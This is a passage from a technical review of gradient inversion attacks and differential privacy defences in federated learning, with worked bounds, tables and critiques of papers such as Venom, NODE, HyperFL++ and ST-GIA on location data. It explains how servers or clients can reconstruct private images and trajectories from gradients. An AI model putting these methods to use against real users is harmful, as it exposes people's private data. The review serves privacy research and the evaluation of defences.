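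Kaissis and colleagues explain that the two runs have the same ε only at the chosen δ of 0.00001. At such a small δ, ε depends mostly on rare outputs that reveal a lot, while an attacker's success at choosing among ten candidates depends on typical outputs. When each step uses a random 1% of the records, a record has a 37% chance of being left out of all 100 steps, in which case the attacker learns nothing about it.

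### Limits on the average error

If a guess within 500 metres counts as a success, the success rate doesn't distinguish a miss of 501 metres from one across the city. Other bounds set a minimum for the attacker's average error. The bound in *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information* (Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten, 2021) is based on Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in the data changes the probability of each possible model. If the Fisher information is small, any unbiased estimate of the data must have a large variance.

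Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, applied this approach to private training. For data scaled to run from 0 to 1, their lower bound on the mean squared error has the form

1 / (4(e^ε − 1))

In a city 30 kilometres wide, this means a typical error of at least 1.2 kilometres per coordinate at ε = 5 and at least 100 metres at ε = 10.

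These bounds apply only to unbiased attackers, whose guesses are right on average for every possible location. At ε = 0.1, the formula gives a minimum error of 46 kilometres per coordinate. Someone who always guesses the city centre is never more than 15 kilometres off in either coordinate, so the bound doesn't apply to them. Anyone who uses prior knowledge is biased in this sense. Even for attackers without such knowledge, the bound can be loose. Hayes and Mahloujifar found that it was far below the error of their best gradient-matching attack.

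*Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi, 2022) avoids this restriction by using Fano's inequality, which limits how often anyone can identify one of *m* candidates from a given amount of information. Identifying one of 5,136 equally likely places takes 12.3 bits. If an output carries one bit of information about the place, the success rate is at most (1 + 1)/12.3, or 16%.

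Ziller, Riess and colleagues argue in *Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors* (2024) that worst-case bounds assume the attacker knows too much, since an attacker who already has a list of candidates that includes the target hardly needs to reconstruct it. The attacker they consider can change the model but knows nothing about the data except its size. This attacker replaces the model with a single weighted sum of the input values, so the gradient with respect to the weights is the input itself. After clipping and noise, the server receives a scaled copy of the data plus Gaussian noise.

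For a record of *N* numbers, the expected correlation between this copy and the original is at most 1/√(1 + *N*σ²). With σ = 1 and *N* = 1,000, that limit is 3.2%, while an attacker choosing among ten candidates can succeed up to 38.9% of the time. Averaging *T* copies divides the noise variance by *T*, so ten observations raise these limits to 10% and 97%. For a record of only ten numbers, a single observation allows a correlation of up to 30%.

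Ziller and colleagues also give a lower bound of *C*²σ² on the mean squared error, but it applies only to the raw noisy copy. With a clipping length of 10,000, the bound is 100 million, even for data between 0 and 1, where a constant guess of 0.5 has an error of at most 0.25. The researchers warn that an attacker could clean up the copy with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise, and they recommend reporting the average-case figures together with the worst-case ones.

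### Why a large ε can still prevent reconstruction

Balle and colleagues found that DP-SGD stopped their reconstruction attacks even at values of ε much too large to prevent membership inference. They reason that a record with many unknown numbers is so hard to guess that multiplying the chance of success by a large factor e^ε still leaves it tiny.

If the attacker knows only that a record of *d* numbers lies somewhere in a ball of radius 1, the chance of guessing it to within a distance *r* is *r*^*d*, and *r*^*d* · e^ε stays below 1 as long as ε is less than *d* · ln(1/*r*). A small colour photograph has 3,072 numbers, while a location has two. The table shows the effect of this difference for a circular city with a radius of 15 kilometres, where a location counts as found if the guess is within 500 metres.

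| What the attacker wants | Chance without any output | ε at which *p*₀e^ε reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|
| A photograph with random pixels, to within half the radius | 10⁻⁹²⁵ | 2,129 |
| Ten unrelated locations | 3 × 10⁻³⁰ | 68 |
| Ten locations, each after the first predictable half the time | 0.0002% | 13 |
| A four-digit licence plate | 0.01% | 9.2 |
| One location | 0.1% | 6.8 |
| Whether someone visited a clinic, at even odds | 50% | 0.7 |

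The argument is strong for photographs only if the attacker is trying to reconstruct the whole image and knows nothing about what photographs look like. It is weak for a single location, which has only two dimensions. Trajectories have more dimensions, but each point makes the next one easier to guess.

*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) strengthens the argument by estimating how varied real images are instead of assuming random pixels. It assumes an attacker who knows the data distribution and every record except the target, sees every noised update, and may use any method, biased or unbiased.

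A lower bound on reconstruction error can be derived in two steps. The first limits how many bits training can reveal about the target record. For DP-SGD, this limit depends only on the noise and the sampling rates, not on the size of the model. With σ = 1, one gradient reveals at most 0.72 bits about a record that is certain to be included. The second step uses rate-distortion theory, from data compression, to find the smallest average reconstruction error possible with that many bits.

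To illustrate the second step, suppose people's locations follow a two-dimensional bell curve. Halving the attacker's error then takes at least two bits of information. Reducing it from 10 kilometres to 500 metres takes at least 8.6 bits, so the server needs at least 12 gradients at σ = 1. A photograph consists of thousands of numbers, so the same few bits reveal much less about each one.

Bourne and Allison compare the attacker's error with a baseline, the error of someone who sees no output and always guesses the average image. At ε = 8, every attacker's error was at least 68% to 75% of the baseline, depending on which of the four image collections they studied. On photographs of faces, it was at least 51% of the baseline at ε = 16. The model at that setting was about one percentage point less accurate than without differential privacy. Measuring the error in a way closer to human perception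 raised the 51% to 59%.

These limits apply to the average over all images, so an attacker may reconstruct particular records or groups more accurately. The proof also assumes that records are independent. Location data badly violates this assumption, since an attacker who knows where someone slept on 199 nights can usually guess where they slept on the 200th without seeing any gradient.

### Bayes' capacity

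In the 2024 study, Biswas and colleagues proposed measuring the risk of reconstruction by Bayes' capacity instead of ε. If the attacker has one guess and all inputs are equally likely, Bayes' capacity is the factor by which seeing the output multiplies the chance of success:

capacity = Σ_*y* max_*x* Pr(*y* | *x*)

For outputs on a continuous scale, such as noised gradients, an integral replaces the sum. The capacity ranges from 1, when the output reveals nothing, to the number of inputs, when it reveals everything. In the coin-flip survey about the clinic, the highest probability of each answer is 3/4, so the capacity is 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5. Seeing the answer raises the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 75%.

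Capacity can never exceed e^ε, and it can be much lower. If a phone uses randomised response to report one of 5,136 places with ε = 5, the capacity is 144. A second independent report of the same place doubles ε to 10 and raises the e^ε bound from 148 to about 22,000, but the capacity stays at 144. The two reports almost always differ, and the attacker can do no better than pick one of them. The attacker's chance of guessing the place therefore remains 2.8%, although ε = 10 would allow 81%.

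The Miracle Theorem shows that capacity also limits other attackers. Seeing the output can't multiply their expected gain by more than the capacity, whatever they already know and whatever counts as success.

Biswas and colleagues derived exact formulas for Gaussian and directional noise. With moderate noise in a model with *n* parameters, these simplify to roughly e^(√*n*/σ) for Gaussian noise on a gradient clipped to length 1, and e^κ for directional noise with concentration κ. The two values are equal when κ = √*n*/σ, where the two kinds of noise also behave almost identically.

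### Comparing Gaussian and directional noise

Both studies used the 13,700-parameter image classifier from the earlier examples. It has three fully connected layers and takes 16-by-16-pixel images of either handwritten digits or clothing. Both used the cosine-matching attack of Geiping and colleagues, with 10,000 iterations and batches of 128 images.

To compare the mechanisms at the same ε and δ, Biswas and colleagues worked out in 2025 how to convert κ into an ordinary guarantee. They calculated the Rényi divergence between the outputs for two gradients that point in opposite directions, which is the worst case. They then accounted for sampling and repeated training, and converted the result to ε in the usual way. On handwritten digits, the results were as follows, where a higher reconstruction error means better protection:

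| ε | κ | σ | Accuracy, directional | Accuracy, Gaussian | Error, directional | Error, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 75 | 1.23 | 33.0% | 86.6% | 4.40 | 3.92 |
| 7.97 | 150 | 0.461 | 52.9% | 89.8% | 4.38 | 3.30 |
| 41.0 | 300 | 0.282 | 69.4% | 90.9% | 4.35 | 3.04 |
| 112 | 400 | 0.204 | 75.4% | 91.6% | 4.34 | 2.89 |

Without a defence, accuracy was 94.0% and the reconstruction error was 1.37. Clipping alone raised the error to 2.64, but the digits were still easy to recognise, so the error is only a rough guide to what an attacker can see.

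At every ε, Gaussian noise gave better accuracy than directional noise but weaker protection against reconstruction. Raising ε clearly weakened the protection that Gaussian noise gave but hardly affected that of directional noise, so ε was a poor basis for comparing the two. Bayes' capacity was a better basis, because similar capacities corresponded to similar reconstruction errors regardless of the type of noise.

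Much of the difference at equal ε probably comes from the amount of noise. In this version of the directional method, the client averages the batch's gradients, rescales the average to length 1 and draws a new direction. The privacy accounting allows for one record reversing the direction of the whole average, whereas Gaussian noise only has to hide one record's share of the batch. At κ = 75, the cosine between the true average and the released gradient is about 0.005. With Gaussian noise at σ = 1.23, it would be about 0.4 if the average gradient had length 0.5.

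The conversion also seems to count too few steps. It uses the sampling rate for a single step, 128 of the 60,000 images, but multiplies the privacy loss by 3, the number of passes through the data. Each pass contains about 469 steps, and counting them all would give directional noise a higher ε for the same κ.

Biswas and colleagues report that directional noise also protects better at equal accuracy. Few of their results allow a direct comparison, and the closest matches come from batches of 16, with κ = 400 and σ = 1.23. On digits, directional noise had an accuracy of 66.9% and an error of 4.04, compared with 68.5% and 3.85 for Gaussian noise. On clothing, directional noise had lower accuracy (56.1% compared with 57.2%) and slightly lower error (2.76 compared with 2.80). Directional noise did slightly better on both datasets by a second measure, visual similarity.

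### What the capacity model assumes

The attacker in both studies considers all remaining inputs equally likely. The Miracle Theorem's upper limit still holds for other attackers, but two mechanisms may rank differently against them, so the one with lower capacity can protect less against a particular attack. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that a lower capacity doesn't guarantee a higher mean squared error, even though the two occurred together in their experiments.

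Their 2024 model also assumes that an attacker who knew the exact gradient could reconstruct the data, which is cautious because different data can produce the same gradient.

The formulas cover every possible gradient of the allowed length, which is a more serious problem for location data. With 13,700 parameters and σ = 1, the capacity for Gaussian noise is more than 10⁵⁰, so it gives no useful limit on guessing one of 5,136 places. If each training example is a single place, those places can produce only 5,136 different gradients in a given model. When applied to these gradients alone, the tighter bound for DP-SGD limits the factor to 28, which corresponds to the 0.54% in the earlier table.

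Both studies also model a single observation. When the attacker sees several outputs with independent noise, the combined capacity is at most the product of the individual capacities, but it may be much smaller, as with the two reports from the phone. For Gaussian noise at σ = 1, for example, ten gradients from the same place raise the limit on the factor from 28 to about 1,800.

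## How attacks fare against noised gradients in experiments

The bounds on reconstruction hold for every attack but are often loose, so researchers need experiments to find out how much noise stops the attacks that people can actually run. These experiments can make a defence look too strong if the attack was weak, or too weak if the attacker had information that a real server would lack.

### Hidden help in the early attacks

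Geiping and colleagues' 2020 cosine-matching attack soon became a standard test for defences. Huang, Gupta and colleagues found in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) that the attack's published code relied on two pieces of information that clients don't need to share.

Batch normalisation layers rescale the numbers inside a network by their average and spread in the current batch. The attack code gave the attacker the exact averages and spreads for the private batch. An attacker without these values can estimate them using the overall averages that clients release at the end of training. Attacking a batch of 16 small CIFAR-10 photographs with these estimates still produced decent pictures with some details missing, but the result for a single large ImageNet photograph was unrecognisable.

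The attacker also knew the labels. A server can read the label of a single image from the last layer's gradient, but in a larger batch it can't tell how many images share a label, or which ones. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so every batch of 16 contains repeats. Reconstructions got worse when the attacker had to infer the labels too.

Huang and colleagues then gave the attacker both advantages and compared three defences on CIFAR-10. Gradient pruning sets the smallest entries of the gradient to zero. MixUp trains on weighted blends of several images, four in this experiment. InstaHide also blends images, then flips the sign of random pixels. The table shows the average perceptual difference (LPIPS), measured with a neural network, between real and reconstructed images. Higher numbers mean better protection.

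| Defence | Accuracy | Difference, batch of 1 | Difference, batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Pruning 90% of entries | 90.6% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Pruning 99.9% of entries | 83.6% | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| MixUp | 92.3% | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| InstaHide | 90.0% | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| InstaHide and 90% pruning | 86.1% | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Pictures were still recognisable after 90% pruning, although the 2019 paper that introduced gradient matching had suggested that 70% was enough. Only the combination in the last row made a batch of 32 almost unrecognisable, and it lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points. Huang and colleagues also estimated that InstaHide would increase the time needed to recover one image from a client with 5,000 images from a quarter of an hour to 934 hours on a graphics processor. That estimate assumes the best attack known in 2021, and a better one could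 be much faster. None of the three defences gives a differential privacy guarantee.

Huang and colleagues did not include DP-SGD in their comparison of defenses. They cite earlier experiments in which enough noise to stop the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 30%. They left testing DP-SGD themselves to future work because most private image models start from a pretrained model, which would have made the comparison unfair.

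### Why a learned prior can remove noise

Ordinary gradient matching treats the gradient it receives as exact. If the gradient contains noise, the attack fits an image whose gradient reproduces the noise too, and the result is often speckled. An attacker can do better by using knowledge of what real data looks like.

Take a single number that follows a bell curve with average *m* and standard deviation *s*. The attacker sees *y*, which is this number plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The best estimate is

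*m* + *s*²/(*s*² + σ²) · (*y* − *m*)

If the noise is a tenth as large as the natural variation, the estimate moves at most 1% of the way from *y* to *m*. If the noise is ten times as large as the variation, the estimate is almost exactly *m*, whatever the true number was.

A gradient has thousands or millions of entries that vary together. Most vectors of that size are not the gradient of any photograph, so an attacker can discard the part of the noise that points in directions real images never produce. In the 13,700-parameter classifier from the earlier examples, noise with σ = 0.01 has length 1.17, which is longer than any gradient clipped to length 1. If the gradients of realistic images all lay close to a flat surface with 50 dimensions, projecting the noisy gradient onto that surface would leave noise of length 0.07, and the true gradient would stand out. At σ = 1, the same step would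 leave noise of length 7, which would still hide the gradient.

A diffusion model learns such regularities from examples. Its designers add varying amounts of noise to clean data and train a network to predict the noise. The network can then remove noise from new inputs in small steps. *Venom* (Hu, Yuan et al., AAAI 2026) describes Mjölnir, a 2025 attack that uses a diffusion model to remove noise from the gradient before ordinary gradient matching.

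Cleaning a gradient can't restore information that the noise has destroyed. If the noisy gradient fits many different images, the attacker's generative model fills in whatever was common in its training data. A model trained on faces will then produce a sharp, convincing face that may not match anyone in the client's data.

### What breaking differential privacy can mean

Denoising a gradient is post-processing, so it can't weaken a valid differential privacy guarantee. An attack's chance of success is still at most *p*₀e^ε + δ, where *p*₀ is the chance without seeing the gradient. This limit applies to the attack in *Venom* too, although the paper's full title includes the phrase "Breaking Differential Privacy".

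An attack can still succeed against noised gradients for several reasons. ε may be so large that the guarantee does not rule out reconstruction. The noise may be too small for the stated ε, for example because someone calculated it for an average over many records and then added it to a single record's gradient. The stated ε may cover only one training round when the attacker sees hundreds. The reconstructed image may also come mostly from the attacker's prior knowledge, in which case a high similarity score is not evidence of a leak.

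Researchers could detect this last problem by giving the attack a gradient from an unrelated image and scoring its output against the original target. Only the improvement over that score comes from the target's gradient.

### Venom

Venom applies the exact attack on clean gradients to the last layer of an image classifier. For a single image, dividing any class's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives *x*, the list of features that enter the layer. With noise, the division fails for any class whose bias gradient is close to zero. Hu and colleagues therefore rank the classes by the product of the weight gradient's length and the bias gradient's size, keep the classes that stand out, and average their estimates of *x*. They smooth the result and pass it to a network that turns noisy features into an image in a single step.

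To train this network, the researchers compute the gradients of other images in the same model, add noise and extract the features. The training procedure uses ε, δ and the clipping length to generate this noise, so their claim that the attack needs no knowledge of the noise distribution is true only of the final step, at most.

The experiments tested the attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on three sets of photographs, with a clipping length of 1 and δ = 0.00001. An image counted as recovered if its structural similarity (SSIM) to the original was above 0.5, where identical images score 1. The table gives the share of images recovered and the average quality in decibels.

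| Dataset | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90%, 21.3 dB | 97%, 28.8 dB | 99%, 33.4 dB |
| CIFAR-10 | 72%, 21.8 dB | 86%, 25.0 dB | 88%, 26.1 dB |
| CIFAR-100 | 65%, 20.9 dB | 78%, 22.9 dB | 88%, 24.6 dB |
| ImageNet | 10%, 19.8 dB | 28%, 22.7 dB | 45%, 24.3 dB |

The attacks by Zhu, Liu and Han and by Geiping and colleagues recovered nothing at any of these settings. At ε = 1, Mjölnir recovered 30% of the CIFAR-10 images and none of the ImageNet images. On a larger network, Venom took 0.88 seconds per ImageNet image once trained, while Mjölnir took more than nine hours.

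The results at ε = 1 are too good for the privacy guarantee to be valid. Since e¹ is about 2.7, an attack can recover 72% of CIFAR-10 images only if a picture chosen without seeing any gradient would match at least 26% of them. Hu and colleagues' formula for their Gaussian noise gives σ of about 4.8 at ε = 1, and for that much noise the tighter bound for DP-SGD raises the 26% to about 65%. No single picture resembles so many different photographs. A guess made without the gradient can't explain the quality of the reconstructions either, because a uniform grey picture would score only about 12 decibels on CIFAR-10, ten less than Venom.

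The gradients in the test therefore probably contained too little noise for their length. One possible reason is that the paper also gives the sensitivity as 2*C*/*m*, where *m* is the smallest number of records on any client. That value is correct when a client averages the clipped gradients of *m* records, but the attack targets the gradient of one image. With *m* = 500, the noise at ε = 1 would have a standard deviation of about 0.02 instead of 4.8, and a good denoiser could remove much of it.

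Venom is evidence that noise that stops gradient matching may not stop an attack that uses a trained network. Its ε covers only one gradient, so a real training run would need more noise than the formula gives for the same ε. At σ = 4.8, an image used in 100 rounds has about as much protection as a single gradient has at σ = 0.48, the noise that Hu and colleagues use for ε = 10.

### Larger batches and text

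Gong and colleagues also tested Laplace noise against ARES, their malicious-server attack, on batches of 32 ImageNet photographs. At ε = 10, the reconstructions averaged about 20 decibels, compared with 105 without noise. At 20 decibels, pixels are typically off by a tenth of the full brightness range, which leaves most photographs recognisable. The team reports that a smaller ε reduced the model's accuracy significantly.

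In the setup described, the client clips its whole gradient and then adds noise, so ε = 10 would have to cover all 32 images together. Under a valid guarantee at that level, seeing the noised gradient could raise an attacker's chance of success by a factor of at most 22,000. Without any gradient, the chance of guessing even one unknown photograph this closely is surely far below one in 22,000, so here too the noise was probably too small for the stated ε.

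Such an error is easy to make with Laplace noise, which must be scaled to the sum of the absolute changes in all entries. A gradient with a million entries and length *C* can have an absolute sum of 1,000*C*. At ε = 10, the noise in each entry would need a scale of 100*C*, which would hide the images completely. Gong and colleagues don't give the sensitivity they used.

ARES also recovered text from Wikipedia articles, but from gradients without added noise. For noised gradients of text, the main evidence is still the mixed results of Faustini and colleagues on BERT and GPT-2. Small amounts of noise may protect text less well than images because words are discrete. An attacker whose estimate is closer to the right word than to any other can recover that word exactly.

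### When noise makes reconstruction easier

A defence can also help an attacker by slowing down training. In *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who is one of the clients. The attacker never sees another client's gradient, but can work out the average update from the difference between two successive global models. It then searches for images that would have produced this average, using an autoencoder, a network trained to generate realistic images from short codes. It also sends harmful updates, such as its own gradient with the sign reversed, to keep the model from learning, so that the other clients' gradients stay informative.

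Yue and colleagues report that a badly chosen defence improved the reconstructed images by 10–15% compared with no defence. That figure covers defences in general, but differential privacy noise was among those that backfired. Ten clients trained on handwritten digits or clothing images and added Gaussian noise to their own updates, with σ of 3, 5 or 7 (ε of 3.3, 1.7 and 1.2, respectively). In the first 20 rounds, more noise tended to make the attacker's reconstructions more accurate. Later in training, strong noise began to protect the data. At σ = 7, the model's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 77.8% on digits and from 73.4% to 59.2% on clothing.

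Defences against harmful updates could also make reconstruction easier. One of them, Krum, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. The attacker then sees the effect of one client's data instead of an average over ten, and training slows down. In several tests, images were still easier to reconstruct with both Krum and noise than with no defence.

This is consistent with differential privacy. ε limits how much the noised updates can reveal, but it doesn't guarantee that noise will weaken a particular attack, because the noise also changes the model that produces the gradients. This study also has the most careful privacy accounting of the attack studies here. The clients clip each example's gradient, and the researchers estimate ε with a method designed for many training steps.

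The reconstructions were still poor. In the first round, the average error per pixel was 0.29 for digits and 0.33 for clothing. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a uniform grey picture would have errors of about 0.31 and 0.35. Yue and colleagues show reconstructions with recognisable shapes, but an autoencoder trained on suitable images tends to produce such shapes from almost any code. A 10–15% improvement on errors this large may not reveal much about any one person's image.

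### Noise at right angles to the gradient

Two papers from November 2026 propose defences that cost less accuracy than differential privacy. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, start from the observation that DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise throughout training, even when the gradients have become small. Their method, NODE, scales the noise to the gradient and works as follows:

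1. Draw a random Gaussian vector.
2. Remove the part that points along the true gradient *g*, so that the rest is at right angles to it.
3. Rescale the rest until the sum of *g* and the noise has a fixed cosine α with *g*, for example 0.1.
4. Send the sum.

At α = 0.1, the noise vector is about ten times as long as the gradient. The update still contains the whole gradient, so the model keeps learning, and the noise shrinks as the gradient does.

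Ren and Zhang trained a network on CIFAR-10 with three clients and batches of 16, and ran five attacks. The table shows the average similarity (SSIM) between real and reconstructed images, so lower numbers mean better protection. CI-Net, which uses a generative network as its prior, was the strongest attack on undefended gradients.

| Defence | Accuracy | Similarity, average of five attacks | Similarity, CI-Net |
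|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Pruning 90% of entries | 89.7% | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| DP-SGD, σ = 0.001 | 87.1% | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| DP-SGD, σ = 0.004 | 85.1% | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| NODE, α = 0.2 | 90.3% | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| NODE, α = 0.1 | 89.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Both DP-SGD settings gave lower accuracy and weaker protection than either version of NODE, so the table contains no comparison at equal accuracy. On chest X-rays, NODE at α = 0.2 was again more accurate than DP-SGD at σ = 0.004 (89.8% compared with 85.0%), but CI-Net's reconstructions were closer to the originals under NODE, with a similarity of 0.29 compared with 0.18. Lowering α to 0.1 reduced NODE's similarity to 0.06 and its accuracy to 89.3%.

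The DP-SGD models in this comparison had almost no formal privacy. Ren and Zhang give σ but no ε. If σ is the usual noise multiplier, a single step at σ = 0.004 has an ε above 30,000 for a record in the batch. Even if they added the noise to the average of 16 clipped gradients, where it would have a greater effect, ε would be about 190 per step. The experiment therefore compares how two ways of adding noise perform against known attacks, and neither offers a useful privacy guarantee.

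Ren and Zhang do state a theorem that NODE has the same privacy budget as DP-SGD with a certain σ, provided that no example's gradient is much longer than the average gradient. Their proof only shows that the amounts of noise are equal. Differential privacy also requires the noise to hide which gradient it was added to, and NODE's noise doesn't. Because the noise is always at right angles to *g*, the update *g*′ that the server receives satisfies

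*g*′ · *g* = ‖*g*‖²

exactly. Suppose a phone trains on one of 5,136 known places and the server has a list of them. The server can compute the gradient for each place and check this equation. The true place passes, and a place with a different gradient passes with probability zero. NODE therefore has no finite ε, however small α is. The five attacks in the experiment start without a list of candidates, so they don't test this weakness.

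### Sending a different set of parameters

*A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes HyperFL++, a system that adds no noise. Each client's model has a feature extractor and a classifier. A second network, called a hypernetwork, generates the feature extractor's parameters from a private list of numbers, so the client doesn't train the extractor directly. The client sends the server only the hypernetwork's parameters and keeps the classifier and the private numbers to itself.

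One experiment compared HyperFL++ with three differentially private methods at ε = 4, using the cosine-matching attack of Geiping and colleagues on 50 images, one at a time. On CIFAR-10, the attack scored 16.2 decibels against ordinary FedAvg, 8.3 against HyperFL++ and between 7.9 and 9.8 against the private methods. A uniform grey picture scores about 12 decibels, so the attack failed against all the defended methods and the differences between their scores are meaningless.

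With 20 clients, FedAvg reached 70.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the private methods reached 29.1%, 50.9% and 52.2%. HyperFL reached 72.0%, and Guo and colleagues report that its successor, HyperFL++, also beat FedAvg in most of their tests. Part of this advantage comes from personalisation. The new system gives each client its own classifier, which helps when most of a client's images belong to only a few classes, as they did here. The comparison is also not at equal accuracy, and the private methods might have stopped this attack with much less noise.

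HyperFL++ has no formal privacy guarantee. Guo and colleagues argue that inversion is infeasible because the server lacks the classifier and so can't compute the gradients it would need to match. But what the client sends still depends on its data. Suppose the last layer of a simple hypernetwork multiplies a private vector *u* by a matrix *φ* to produce the feature extractor's parameters *θ*. By the chain rule, the gradient for row *r* of the matrix is

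∂*L*/∂*φ*ᵣ = *u*ᵣ · ∂*L*/∂*θ*

Every row is a multiple of the feature extractor's ordinary gradient, so after a single training step the server can recover that gradient's direction, up to its sign. Cosine matching requires little more than the direction. The ratios between the rows also reveal *u* up to a constant factor.

The server would still have to guess the classifier, and several local steps would obscure the gradient. HyperFL++ also compresses the matrix, so the server receives only certain combinations of the gradient's entries. These obstacles may well make an attack difficult, but tests of an attack designed for clients that send ordinary gradients can't measure how difficult.

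## DP-SGD and geo-indistinguishability compared on location data

Zheng and colleagues tested DP-SGD and geo-indistinguishability against ST-GIA, their gradient inversion attack for trajectories. In both cases, the phones added the noise themselves. The researchers also tested a version of geo-indistinguishability by Takagi and colleagues that measures distance along roads.

### Attack success and accuracy

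On the New York bus data, ST-GIA located the following shares of points to within 500 metres:

| Defence | ε = 1 | ε = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 6% | 51% |
| Geo-indistinguishability | 8% | 54% |
| Geo-indistinguishability along roads | 11% | 56% |

Without a defence, the attack located 89.5% of the points in round 1 and 42.5% in round 50. All three defences stopped most reconstructions at ε = 1, and DP-SGD protected slightly better than the others at both settings.

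At ε = 50, DP-SGD offers no meaningful formal guarantee, since e⁵⁰ is about 5 × 10²¹. Any protection comes from the practical difficulty of searching with a noisy gradient. At ε = 1, if the guarantee covers everything the server received, the attack can succeed at most 2.7 times as often as a guess made without gradients. A success rate of 6% therefore implies that such a guess would be right at least 2.2% of the time. That is plausible for buses, which keep to a limited number of routes, so a good part of the 6% may come from what the attacker already knew.

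Zheng and colleagues also compared how well the models predicted the next location. At equal attack success, DP-SGD mostly gave the worst predictions. In their follow-up paper, which introduced ST-GIA+, they found the same on both the bus data and the Gowalla check-ins. There, they measured accuracy as how often the true next location was among the model's top five predictions.

### Why DP-SGD predicted worst

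The team attributes this to DP-SGD being a general method that ignores how location data works. The amount of noise is probably a large part of the reason. Geo-indistinguishability changes two numbers per point, while DP-SGD changes every parameter of the model. Suppose 100 phones, the number in these experiments, train a model with 13,700 parameters, and each adds enough noise for ε = 1 in a single round. The noise multiplier is then about 4.8, and the noise in the average update has length 56, compared with at most 1 for the update itself.

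A phone that trains on noised locations sends a gradient computed from a plausible trip. If the noise moves a bus stop by 300 metres, the gradient still shifts the model's predictions towards roughly the right neighbourhood.

The test also favours location noise, because an attack counts as failed if it misses by more than 500 metres, and location noise directly causes such misses. DP-SGD also hides timestamps and makes it harder to tell whether a trip was in the training data, but the test measures neither effect.

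The ranking could change with more phones. In the example, DP-SGD noise has a standard deviation of 0.48 in any one direction of the average update, but with 10,000 phones per round it would be 0.048. Noise in a model's input locations doesn't average out this way, so DP-SGD might catch up in a deployment as large as Gboard's.

### Choosing from a list of allowed places

Zheng and colleagues' own defence kept the highest accuracy at the same level of attack success in both papers. The first of its two parts, a mechanism called PGEM, replaces each true location with one from a "constraint domain", a set of places the user chooses. A student who spends most of her time on campus might choose all the locations there.

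If the true location is *x*, PGEM reports place *c* from the domain *C* with probability

Pr(*c*) = e^(−ε_*t*·*d*(*x*, *c*)/2) / Σ e^(−ε_*t*·*d*(*x*, *c*′)/2)

Here ε_*t* is the budget for round *t*, *d* can be the shortest distance by road, and the sum runs over all places *c*′ in the domain. This is the mechanism of Takagi and colleagues with a separate list of outputs for each user.

Suppose the student's domain consists of a library, a canteen 200 metres along the same road and a dormitory 400 metres beyond that. With ε_*t* = 6.9 per kilometre, the probabilities are as follows:

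| True location | Reports library | Reports canteen | Reports dormitory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 62% | 31% | 8% |
| Canteen | 29% | 57% | 14% |

A user at the library is about 2.2 times as likely to be reported at the library as a user at the canteen, which is within the permitted factor of 4.

Every report lies inside the domain, which keeps the reports useful because the student never appears to be across town. But the reports also gradually reveal the domain, and the guarantee covers only differences between places inside it. A campus less than a kilometre across offers no protection by the 500-metre criterion, because an attacker who guesses its centre always succeeds. The definition also allows the domain to change over time. If a user narrows it to a single address at night, PGEM reports that address every time.

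A domain therefore has to include plenty of places the user doesn't visit, and the user has to choose it without looking at the trajectory it is meant to protect.

### Spending a share of the remaining budget

The second part of the defence divides the total budget ε among the training rounds. Gradients reveal most in the early rounds, so Zheng and colleagues wanted more noise there. Each round gets a share of whatever budget is left:

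ε_*t* = e^(−γ_*t*) · (ε − ε₁ − … − ε_*t*₋₁)

A higher γ_*t* is supposed to mark a riskier round, and it gives that round a smaller share. But a small share of a full budget can be more than a large share of what remains later. Suppose γ stays at 0.9, so that each round takes e^(−0.9), or 41%, of the remaining budget. For a total of 50 per kilometre, and a large open domain with closely spaced places, this gives:

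| Round | Share of the total budget | ε in this round, per km | Average displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 20.3 | 200 m |
| 2 | 24% | 12.1 | 330 m |
| 3 | 14% | 7.2 | 560 m |
| 5 | 5.0% | 2.5 | 1.6 km |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.19 | 22 km |

About 0.5% of the privacy budget remains after ten rounds. The first round, which is the easiest to attack, gets the least noise, and the later rounds get so much that the model can hardly learn anything from them.

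A γ that starts high and falls would avoid this. To spend the budget evenly over *T* rounds, γ_*t* has to equal ln(*T* − *t* + 1). For 50 rounds, γ starts at 3.9 and falls to zero. To protect the first round more than the others, γ has to start higher.

Zheng and colleagues calculate γ from the results of attacks:

γ_*t* = 1 / (α·*F*₁(AD_*t*) + β·*F*₂(AIT_*t*))

AD is the distance between the true and the reconstructed location, and AIT is the number of iterations the attack needs. The weights α and β add up to 1. The functions *F*₁ and *F*₂ are not specified, although they determine whether the schedule works as intended.

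The simplest choice is to make *F*₁ proportional to the distance and independent of the iterations. In the follow-up, the error of the ST-GIA attack on the undefended bus data rose from 17 in round 1 to 65 in round 10 and 217 in round 20. If the error rises steadily between those rounds and *F*₁ is scaled so that round 1 gets 1% of the budget, round 7 gets the largest share, about 12%, and less than 1% is left after round 15. The first round is now well protected, but a training run of 50 rounds would have almost no budget for the last 35.

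### Early or late

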